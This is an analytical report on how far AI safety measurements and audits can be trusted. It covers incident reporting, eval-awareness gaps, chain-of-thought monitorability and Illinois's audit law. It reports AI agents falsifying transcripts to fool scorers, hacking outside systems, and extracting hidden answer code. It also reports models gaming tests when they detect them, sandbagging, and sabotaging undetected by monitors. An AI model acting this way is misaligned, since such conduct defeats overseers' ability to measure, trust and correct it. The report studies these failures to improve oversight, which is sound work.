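American nuclear regulators combine harm and remaining barriers into one number, the probability that a fault would have led to core damage. Nobody has a comparable model for AI agents, so a single severity score would mostly be a guess. It seems better to record the four facts separately and let auditors weight them. The refinery tiers are a partial precedent because they classify releases by consequence, whatever the cause. A similar rule for AI incidents would at least stop developers from leaving one out by calling it a configuration error.

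Reporting schemes are at an early stage. The OECD runs a public monitor that sorts events into incidents, which caused harm, and hazards, which could plausibly have caused it. Its entry *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) is useful as an index, but an AI system wrote the summary, and a monitor of public events can't include those that developers don't disclose. METR wants companies to log their agents' misbehaviour systematically and investigate the root causes of the most serious cases. The Decoder reports that METR would ideally have independent researchers do this. Australia's government is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related cybersecurity incidents, which OpenAI supports. Some laws elsewhere already require reports of the most serious cases.

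Whichever scheme is adopted, its reporting threshold will matter more than its form. A duty to report only harm would have excluded all three Gemini cases and every action in AISI's test, along with most of the information about which barriers are failing. Regulators would be overwhelmed with trivial cases if every attempt had to be reported. One workable rule would be to report any action on an outside system that the operator had not authorised, within a few days and with whatever facts are available, and to log failed attempts internally for auditors to sample.

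The auditor should also compare those logs with network records that the agents can't alter. Wijk and colleagues examined transcripts and found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of them. The changes were small and aimed at the automatic scorer, but anyone using the transcripts to count incidents could have missed some of what the agents did.

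## How far can today's AI safety measurements be trusted as indicators?

The agents at Hugging Face falsified records to fool an automatic scorer, but a test of an AI model can mislead an auditor even when every record is genuine. A model that scores at expert level in biology may be little help to someone doing laboratory work, and a model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. Researchers have no catastrophe to check these measurements against, so they compare them with outcomes they can observe.

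### Do high biology scores mean dangerous help?

AI models outperform experts on several written tests of biology, and many people worry that they could help a novice make a dangerous virus. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether models that score well on such tests also help novices succeed in the laboratory. They recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to teach themselves a set of tasks, including three core tasks that together model how to make a virus from its genetic sequence. A statistician randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

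Four of the 77 AI users (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 participants without AI (6.6%). The rates are similar, but nine successes are too few to show much about AI's effect. The ratio between the two success rates has a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI seriously hindering novices or more than doubling their chances. If AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial of this size would have detected it only 36% of the time, and if it had tripled them, 73%. The researchers had expected success rates of about 19% and 40%. With so few people succeeding, they would have needed about 800 participants for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling.

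Hong and colleagues also combined all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than a planned one. But other results also suggest that AI helped somewhat. At 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more AI users than others got through, and 69% of AI users succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the others.

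The trial therefore makes a very large benefit unlikely for an average novice using the models of mid-2025. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted core-task completion rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it, which were too high for both groups. One likely reason is that biology benchmarks use expert questions in expert language, while a novice may not know what to ask or may miss a wrong answer. The models often gave participants incorrect DNA sequences. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

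An auditor still can't use the result to dismiss a high biology score. A trained biologist might get much more out of the same model, and Hong and colleagues say their findings may not be a suitable worst-case estimate. The result also becomes outdated quickly. OpenAI and Anthropic released new models during the trial, and the paper appeared six months after the last session. At the rate mentioned earlier of one major model every 110 days, about two more generations would have come out between the start of the trial and its publication.

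### A score that depends on how testers treat cheating

METR's time horizon is a common measure of what AI agents can do. It is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. When METR (2026) tried to measure it for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than with any public model it had tested in the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. The time horizon depends mostly on how METR scores such attempts:

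| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The last figure is at least 24 times the first, and METR considers none of them robust.

Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on five and fails two. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure and 80% if it counts as success. If the testers leave out the five cases of cheating, the rate is 60%, but with only five tasks left, the confidence interval is about 15% to 95%.

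How to score cheating depends on what the auditor wants to know. The usual rule, which counts a stolen answer as a failure, probably understates a model's ability, since the model might have been able to work the answer out, but counting every stolen answer as a success probably overstates it. An auditor concerned about cyberattacks might give some credit for breaking into the test software, since this takes similar skills. She could also ask the testers to close the loophole and run the task again, though the model may find another.

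METR still concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, based on the general trend in AI and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. This judgement was reasonable, but the time horizon contributed little to it, and the company under evaluation supplied part of the evidence. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says this did not change its conclusions, but warns the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

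### Do models behave the same way in tests and in real use?

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compares how six models behaved in a test of whether agents respect warnings with how they behaved in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the test, whereas the usual fear is that a model will recognise a test and behave better. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that the gap ranged from 10 to 37 percentage points and that the real cases came from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. In 57% to 84% of the test cases, but also in 5% to 24% of the real ones, the models wrote in their reasoning that they were being tested.

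The models' behaviour depended on their guess about the test's purpose. When a model correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, it succeeded 61% of the time. When it guessed that the test was about resisting malicious instructions planted by an attacker, it succeeded only 23% of the time, presumably because it treated the warning as one of the attacker's tricks. An experiment by Hsu and Arnesen supports this explanation. Telling the models only that they were in an evaluation did not significantly change their success rate, but telling them the right or wrong purpose moved it substantially in opposite directions.

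This test made the models look more dangerous than they were, which is safer than the opposite mistake. But the gap between test scores and real use differed so much between models that it could reverse a ranking. Suppose model A respects warnings 80% of the time in real use and scores 10 points lower on the test, while model B respects them 90% of the time and scores 37 points lower. Model A would score 70% and model B 53%, so an auditor would prefer the worse model. This matters because, according to Infobae, OpenAI sees comparing models as one of the main uses of fixed tests like this one.

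The researchers could match test cases to real ones only approximately, so part of the gap may exist because the test cases were harder. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, say that models' recognition of tests has also influenced tests of alignment. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that within a few months Chinese models went from almost never recognising evaluations to doing so nearly as often as American models.

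### Fewer flags, or a weaker monitor?

To count how often a model recognises a test, researchers have to rely on its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. If models stop writing down their suspicions, the count will fall even though they still recognise the tests.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's, because Astra has more control over what it writes and is less likely to include anything incriminating. In tests that pushed it to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately underperform without being detected and sometimes carried out sabotage that OpenAI's monitors missed. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI documents that describe the change more strongly, as a "substantial decrease".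 Most of this evidence comes from tests in which people instructed the model to evade the monitors, so it shows that Astra can hide misbehaviour but doesn't establish that it usually does.

OpenAI considers Astra better aligned than its predecessor, Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. Astra may have improved, but if the flags depended partly on written reasoning, the monitor may also have missed more misbehaviour. Similarly, a falling count of near misses at a refinery could mean that fewer occurred or that more went undetected.

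An auditor could separate the two explanations by measuring what share of misbehaviour the monitor catches. In an invented example, testers instruct each model to misbehave in 50 tasks, and the monitor catches 40 cases with the old model and 25 with the new one. In ordinary use, the monitor flags 100 cases with the old model and 50 with the new one. Dividing the flags by the detection rates gives estimates of 125 and 100 true cases, so misbehaviour has fallen by 20%, although flags have fallen by half. The calculation assumes that the monitor catches instructed misbehaviour as often as spontaneous misbehaviour and raises no false alarms.

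Good results may offer little comfort if models can hide their misbehavior. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly and that OpenAI caught it, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse misbehavior. METR wrote that it could become more concerned if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection.

### Safety or general capability?

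A safety score may also improve just because a model is more capable. In 2024, Richard Ren and colleagues compared many models' safety benchmark scores with a summary measure of their general ability, and found that several of the safety scores closely tracked it. They used the term "safetywashing" for developers presenting capability gains as progress in safety.

The results from OpenAI's six models suggest how this could happen in newer tests. Suppose a less capable model correctly guesses the purpose of the test 60% of the time and a more capable one 80% of the time. If both succeed in 61% of the cases where they guess correctly and 23% of the others, the first will score 46% and the second 53%. The second will look safer, even though the two succeed equally often when they interpret the test the same way.

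A safety benchmark that correlates with capability can still be useful, because more capable models may really make fewer careless mistakes. But capability also increases the damage that the remaining mistakes could do. Since an auditor can measure capability directly, she needs to know whether the safety score adds any information beyond it. As with offshore safety surveys and leak logs, researchers could test this by checking whether, among models of similar capability, those with better safety scores also behave better in real use. Six models from one company are too few for this test.

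The measure of how easily people can monitor a model's reasoning seems to pass one part of this test. Astra is more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol but scored worse, so a developer can't expect the score to rise just because its models become more capable.

### Forecasting failures that are too rare to see in tests

Even a perfectly realistic test may be too small to rule out rare failures. If testers send 1,000 dangerous requests and the model refuses them all, its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, by the rule of three. At that rate, a service that received a million such requests would give about 3,000 harmful answers.

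Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from each request. A model's answers vary, so a request that it refuses once might succeed on the thousandth try. The chance that a request produces the harmful behaviour is its elicitation probability. For a specific harmful sentence, researchers can calculate that probability from the probabilities the model assigns to each word, even if the model never produces the sentence.

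The forecast uses extreme value theory, like the work on near collisions at road junctions. The researchers first convert each elicitation probability p into a score, using natural logarithms:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

A higher score means a more dangerous request. If 1 in n requests has a score of at least ψ, then for the most dangerous requests the relationship is roughly a straight line:

ln(1/n) = aψ + b

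The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores in their sample, then extend the line to a larger number of requests.

Suppose that in a sample of 1,000 requests, 1 in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 1 in a million, and 1 in 1,000 has one of at least 1 in 10,000. As powers of ten, these probabilities are 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, so the exponent shrank by a third when the number of requests grew tenfold. If the straight line holds, it will shrink by a third each time:

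| Number of requests | Exponent | Elicitation probability of the most dangerous request |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | −4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | −2.67 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | −1.78 | 1 in 60 |

The testers would almost certainly have seen no harmful answers to their 1,000 requests, yet they can forecast that one request in 100,000 will produce a harmful answer about one time in 60. An attacker who found that request could repeat it until it worked. But the forecast is sensitive to the sample. If the 1-in-1,000 request had a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, instead of 1 in 10,000, the forecast for 100,000 requests would be fifty times lower, about 1 in 3,000.

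Small probabilities also add up across many requests. If each of 100,000 requests has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, there is about a 10% chance that at least one will.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000. They report that these forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. This rose to 86% for forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000. However, the typical error across all settings was about fiftyfold, so some of the misses must have been very large. The method underestimated the danger 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the requests instead of only the most dangerous ones.

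Few refinery indicators have been tested this directly. But the researchers forecast at most about a thousandfold beyond their sample, and going from 1,000 requests to a billion would be a millionfold extrapolation.

The method also assumes that requests in deployment resemble those in the sample, and the researchers did not test what happens when they don't. Attackers change their approach when one fails, and researchers can't use a sample of clumsy requests to predict how well a trick that nobody has invented yet will work. A model that recognises a test may also respond to the sample differently from how it would respond to customers. Jones and colleagues suggest drawing the sample from past use or a small trial release. This should help, but OpenAI warns, according to Infobae, that models can spot even a simulation built from real conversations if the simulated responses from software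 tools contain inconsistencies.

### Does an indicator still work on the next model?

An auditor may validate a test on one model and then find that it fails on the next. The forum post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) compared two versions of an Anthropic model on a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. Fable 5.1 cheated in 57% of runs, and in 53% when the instructions began with a statement that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same statement cut Fable 5.2's rate from 34% to 7%.

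Fable 5.2 also looked more honest on a broader set of these traps, cheating about 10% of the time, compared with about 30% for the next-best model. But it cheated on an ordinary programming task with a flawed scorer, and peralice thinks it exploits weak scoring about as much as the next-best model does. These results come from a couple of days' work, and the post calls them very tentative. If they hold up, the traps are a worse guide to ordinary behaviour for the later of two versions of the same product. They would also mean that telling a model about a test can matter, even though it made no significant difference to the six OpenAI models.

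Test design can also favour a newer model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a fixed set of jailbreaks that attackers designed to beat earlier models. Suppose two models are each vulnerable to 10% of all jailbreaks, independently of each other. If testers collect 100 jailbreaks that beat the old model, the new one will resist about 90 of them, although it is no safer. OpenAI acknowledges that it expected the earlier models to do worse for this reason. It also tested the models with automated attackers that adapt to each model's answers, which is a fairer comparison, and Astra again did better than the earlier models.

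AI developers can re-validate an indicator much faster than a refinery can. A developer can run thousands of tests on a new model before release, whereas an average American refinery has one Tier 1 event about every 14 months. Testers can also change one line of the instructions and rerun the same task, but a refinery manager can't rerun a past year to test the effect of better alarms. OpenAI has started to track the gap between its safety tests and real use. An auditor therefore has good reason to ask for new evidence with each major model rather than accept the previous model's validation.

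However, running more tests reduces only random error. With 10,000 runs, a success rate of 46% has a margin of error of about one percentage point, but the gap between the test and real use was 10 to 37 points. A developer needs records of real use to measure that gap, and it won't have many until people are using the model. It can start with records from its own staff, though their work may differ from that of customers. Some checks also can't be sped up with more computing power. The biology trial took eight weeks because people had to learn to grow cells.

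Even a quick re-validation uses a surrogate outcome, such as whether an agent respects warnings during programming work. Testers can confirm repeatedly that it does without being able to confirm that it would accept being shut down in a crisis.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object more generally to judging AI models by tests at the end of development. They point out that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout their design, not because they survive testing. The way a developer trained its model is therefore also evidence for an auditor. For example, METR praised OpenAI for not training its model against the chain of thought, because penalising incriminating reasoning could teach a model to conceal its intentions. An auditor can check the training records for such penalties, and what she finds affects how far she should trust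 a monitor that reads the chain of thought.

Checks of this kind require access to the company. In November 2026, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* described a plan for staff from the research organisation to spend six weeks at OpenAI, assessing how well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and gaming of scorers. If OpenAI released a major model every 110 days and had each one reviewed this way, the reviewers would be there for more than a third of the year.

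## What do AI audit rules measure, and would it warn of a catastrophe?

OpenAI agreed to Transluce's assessment voluntarily. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, will require large AI developers to hire outside auditors every year from 2028. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) notes that similar laws in California and New York do not require annual audits. New York's legislature had passed an audit requirement, but according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), it was removed after months of negotiation under heavy industry influence.

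### What will auditors in Illinois look at?

The audit requirement applies to companies with over $500 million in yearly revenue that train the largest models. It concerns catastrophic risk, which the Act defines as a risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Each company must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company sets its capability thresholds, which safeguards it applies when a model reaches them, and how it manages risks from using its models internally. The Act does not set any threshold levels.

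The auditor then reports whether the company "substantially complied" and describes any material deviations. The report is mostly an activity measure, because she checks whether the company ran the tests it promised and reviewed the results before releasing a model.

Her report must also contain "a detailed assessment" of the company's internal controls. She could base it on the organisation chart and interviews with managers, or on unannounced drills that test whether staff notice an agent leaving its test environment. Only the drills would give her a test-failure measure. The Act leaves the choice to "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which hardly exist yet for AI safety.

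Companies must separately report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 72 hours, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. This is a failure-in-use measure, but three of the four kinds of incident count only once harm has occurred. If thieves copied a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), the company would not have to report the incident under the theft category until it led to death or injury.

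The fourth kind does not require an injury. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The attack on Hugging Face might qualify, because the agents falsified records during a test of hacking rather than deception. OpenAI could argue that fooling an automatic scorer did not make a catastrophe materially more likely. The other break-ins of 2026 probably would not qualify, because the agents got into outside systems without deceiving their developers.

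The audit also covers only the part of the Act on frameworks and risk assessments. The 72-hour rule is in another part, so the auditor does not have to check whether the company reported every incident it should have.

### What do the other rules add?

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that includes how they assess catastrophic risks and use third-party assessments (Mondaq's *The Big Long List Of U.S. AI Laws*). According to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and parts of the EU's AI Act generally rely on developers to assess and disclose their own risks.

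The EU also has a code of practice for general-purpose AI, which many leading developers have signed. According to Gomez and colleagues, the code's eighth commitment is that each signatory will make someone responsible for checking how the company manages its largest risks, and will report the results to the board. The company can use its own staff for these checks.

The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary and, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), one page long. Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed it, agreeing to monitor their models, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and have a committee of independent directors oversee all of this. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December they agreed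 each company would hire its auditor by the end of 2026 and have minimum standards for its internal controls by the end of January 2027.

The table sorts the main requirements by Hopkins's three kinds of measure.

| Rule | Requirement | Kind of measure |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Publish a framework and follow it, with a yearly outside audit | Activity |
| Illinois | Have the auditor assess internal controls | Activity if she reads documents, test failure if she tests the controls |
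| Illinois | Report critical safety incidents | Failure in use, mostly after someone is hurt |
| Illinois | Send the state summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months | Activity, though a summary may contain test results |
| California and New York | Publish risk assessments and report incidents | Activity, and failure in use |
| EU code, commitment 8 | Make someone responsible for checking risk management and report to the board | Activity |
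| White House accord | Have an outsider assess whether controls and monitoring work | Test failure, if the outsider tests them |
| White House accord | Keep models from accessing outside systems in unintended ways | Failure in use, if anyone counts the breaches |

Illinois also requires companies to publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new model. The assessments describe the hazard, so they don't fit any of the three kinds.

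The accord is the least binding of these documents, but on paper its test comes closest to the right one. Its auditor is supposed to find out whether the safeguards work, while the auditor in Illinois mainly checks whether the company did what it had written down. But the accord's test is whether safeguards work "as intended", and the company decides what they are intended to do. A monitor designed to review agents' actions once a week could pass even though the agents at Hugging Face needed less than 13 hours to gain administrator-level access. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets no common testing method, and nobody can enforce it.

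A yearly audit could also miss a problem that develops quickly. OpenAI's agents had found a way onto the internet by 26 May and attacked Hugging Face on 11 July. An auditor who visited on a random day of the year would have had about a one-in-eight chance of arriving between those dates.

### Can a company comply and still be dangerous?

Suppose a company's framework requires strict safeguards once a model scores 70% on a hacking test. Its new model scores 60%, so the company releases it without those safeguards. In the earlier invented example with 200 criminal groups, a model with that score and no safeguards had a 33% chance each year of enabling at least one attack that caused $500 million in damage. The auditor finds that the company ran the test properly, recorded the score and followed its own rule, so she has to report that the company complied.

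The penalties may make this worse. A company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million for each later violation. A specific promise is easier to break than a vague one, so the company's lawyers have a reason to prefer wording such as "we may also solicit external expert input". The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights gives that phrase as an example of a commitment that nobody can meaningfully audit.

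A pass is therefore weak evidence that a company is careful. If 95% of careful companies and 85% of careless ones pass (invented figures), an auditor who started out undecided about a company should be only 53% confident that it is careful if it passes, but 75% confident that it is careless if it fails. So this kind of audit is more useful for finding careless companies than for confirming that the others are careful.

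The best argument for compliance audits is that they create the records that better indicators depend on. At Texas City, the share of agreed safety actions that staff had closed was also an activity measure. Its fall was one of the clearer warnings before the explosion, and it was visible only because the refinery had kept count.

The Illinois law should produce several useful series of this kind. Auditors must describe and explain each material deviation, so later auditors can see which ones recur. A company that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so outsiders could count how often it loosens a threshold. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights also expects the law to encourage better auditing methods. Audits don't begin until 2028, so the center thinks technology trade groups had a weak argument when they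 called the requirement premature because there were no certified auditors or agreed standards.

That leaves time to write standards, but at one major release every 110 days, companies will release about five generations of models between the signing of the law and the first audits. Outsiders will also see only part of the records. Companies can redact the published reports to protect trade secrets and security, and from 2029 the state will publish only anonymised, combined incident figures. Combined reports at BP hid the condition of individual refineries, and these figures could similarly hide problems at individual AI companies.

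The requirements could still change. In late November, Fox 32 Chicago's *New Illinois laws in 2027* still listed the law as taking effect on 1 January 2027, a year before the audits start. The state can let companies follow a federal rule instead, but only if that rule requires equivalent outside audits. There is no comprehensive federal AI law yet (CBS News' *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations*).

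### Conclusions that expire

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes a more demanding kind of audit. Auditors would see confidential material, such as training processes and governance records, and interview staff. They would verify the company's claims and judge its practices against regulations and industry best practice. They could choose their own measurements instead of just confirming the company's.

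The proposal has four assurance levels, which show how much confidence an audit deserves. At level 1, the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them and mostly assess a single system. At level 2, they get more access, rely less on the company's word and look at the whole company. Brundage and colleagues want the most advanced developers to reach this level soon. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At level 4, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important.

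Auditing the whole company matters because a model can be safe in one setting and dangerous in another. In most of the 2026 break-ins, a test environment was connected to the internet by mistake. Auditors who tested only the public version of the model, with its filters on, would have had no reason to look at that connection.

Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to state the assumptions behind each conclusion, and want the conclusion to lapse automatically when an important assumption fails. Auditors would review slow-changing matters such as governance periodically, look again after a new release or serious incident, and monitor fast-changing systems automatically. Leveson similarly advises monitoring the assumptions behind a design.

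A calculation shows why a yearly report needs such conditions. Suppose a conclusion depends on ten assumptions, each with an independent 5% chance of failing in any month. There is a 40% chance that at least one will fail within a month, and it is almost certain that at least one will fail within a year.

But a conclusion can lapse only if the auditor learns that the assumption behind it has failed. An auditor could have learned in May that OpenAI's agents were getting online only if she had her own access to the network logs or a rule required staff to tell her.

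The levels grade confidence in a finding, not how safe the company is. An auditor could establish at level 4, with deceit ruled out, that a company follows a framework whose thresholds are in the wrong place. Comparing the company with the industry's best practice helps only if that practice is good. Stelling and colleagues would have given only about half marks even to a company that combined the best parts of all twelve published frameworks.

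Several of the people behind the proposal work for organisations that assess AI developers, including METR and Transluce. They know the practical obstacles well, but they may also benefit from more auditing.

### Do the frameworks imply too much confidence?

*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, makes a harsher criticism. It reviews five companies' safety frameworks, dated from December 2023 to March 2025, and argues that they list known dangers but never estimate the total risk, which includes dangers nobody has thought of. The three are writers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that warns that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction, but the paper gives their own views, not the institute's.

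The frameworks try to avoid the dangers that people can detect, and some support research into better detection, but they do little about dangers that nobody can detect yet. Nuclear operators understand their reactors well enough to survive even several unforeseen failures. AI developers don't understand their models this well, so they can't know how many dangers their lists leave out.

Collman and colleagues also object that companies treat a low test score as proof of low ability. A test shows only the minimum of what a model can do, since someone may later get better results from it, or the model may have underperformed on purpose. They also point out that Anthropic left highly persuasive AI out of its commitments because the danger was too poorly understood, which is not evidence that the danger is small.

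In MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, also a personal essay, a former ExxonMobil reliability engineer distinguishes evident failures from hidden ones. An evident failure is noticeable during normal operation, like a flat tyre on a moving car. A hidden failure, like a flat spare tyre, goes unnoticed until someone needs the part. The engineer fears that training a model to pass deception tests may teach it to deceive more skilfully, which would turn an evident failure into a hidden one.

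Incident reports mostly capture evident failures. Someone has to test a safeguard to find a hidden failure before an emergency. Of the rules above, only the voluntary accord clearly calls for an outside check of whether safeguards work.

Some of the details that Collman and colleagues criticise are out of date, because companies have since rewritten their frameworks. Their belief that superintelligence would most likely end in disaster is also a confident forecast about something nobody understands. But one can accept their criticism without accepting that forecast, because the company that releases a model should have to show that the risk is acceptable.

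Collman and colleagues want companies to publish their estimates of the remaining risk, even if these are guesses. The risk models described earlier can disagree by a factor of ten, so any estimate would be easy to attack. They answer that exposing estimates to criticism is largely the reason to publish them, since people can't correct an unpublished estimate. The objection would be stronger if companies were waiting for better estimates before releasing their models.

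Auditors could also get some evidence about how much a framework leaves out. Collman and colleagues describe how oil companies separate incidents caused by documented risks from those the organisation had not expected. If an AI company had 20 incidents in a year, and 8 of them happened in ways its framework did not mention, the share of surprises would be 40%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 22% to 61%. A company with a share this high should not claim to have covered the main dangers. A low share would be only weak evidence that a company had covered them, because the worst surprise may not have happened yet.

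### What could an audit report honestly state?

The following specimen concerns an invented company and keeps the tests, the results and their limits apart.

> In March, the auditors tested version 3 of the company's model with its public safeguards switched on. Six experienced testers made 300 attempts over four weeks to get its help with a serious cyberattack. The auditors also ran 20 unannounced drills in which an agent tried to leave its test environment, and inspected 60 safety fixes the company had recorded as complete. They found that the company had followed its framework. None of the 300 attempts succeeded. If the attempts were independent, the true success rate for such testers is probably below 1%, but six people made all of them, so the uncertainty is larger. Security staff noticed 17 of the 20 drills within an hour (85%, with a 95% confidence interval of 64% to 95%), and three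 of the 60 fixes did not work. Attackers with more time or new methods might still succeed, and the model may behave differently in real use. The company gave no evidence that its capability thresholds correspond to a particular level of danger, and the auditors did not find any. The auditors therefore give no probability of a catastrophe, and this report does not imply that the probability is low. These conclusions expire after 90 days, or earlier if the company changes the model or its safeguards, or if an agent reaches an outside system without permission. The company has agreed to tell the auditors within 24 hours if any of these events happens.

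An auditor in Illinois could submit most of this under the headings the law requires, such as her methods and the information she reviewed. The law does not require her to state what her findings cannot show.

The company must also publish a high-level summary alongside the redacted report, and it may well leave out the limits of the findings. The auditor can make them harder to leave out by stating them in the finding itself. "Six testers failed to bypass the safeguards in 300 attempts over four weeks" is harder to quote misleadingly than "the safeguards are robust".
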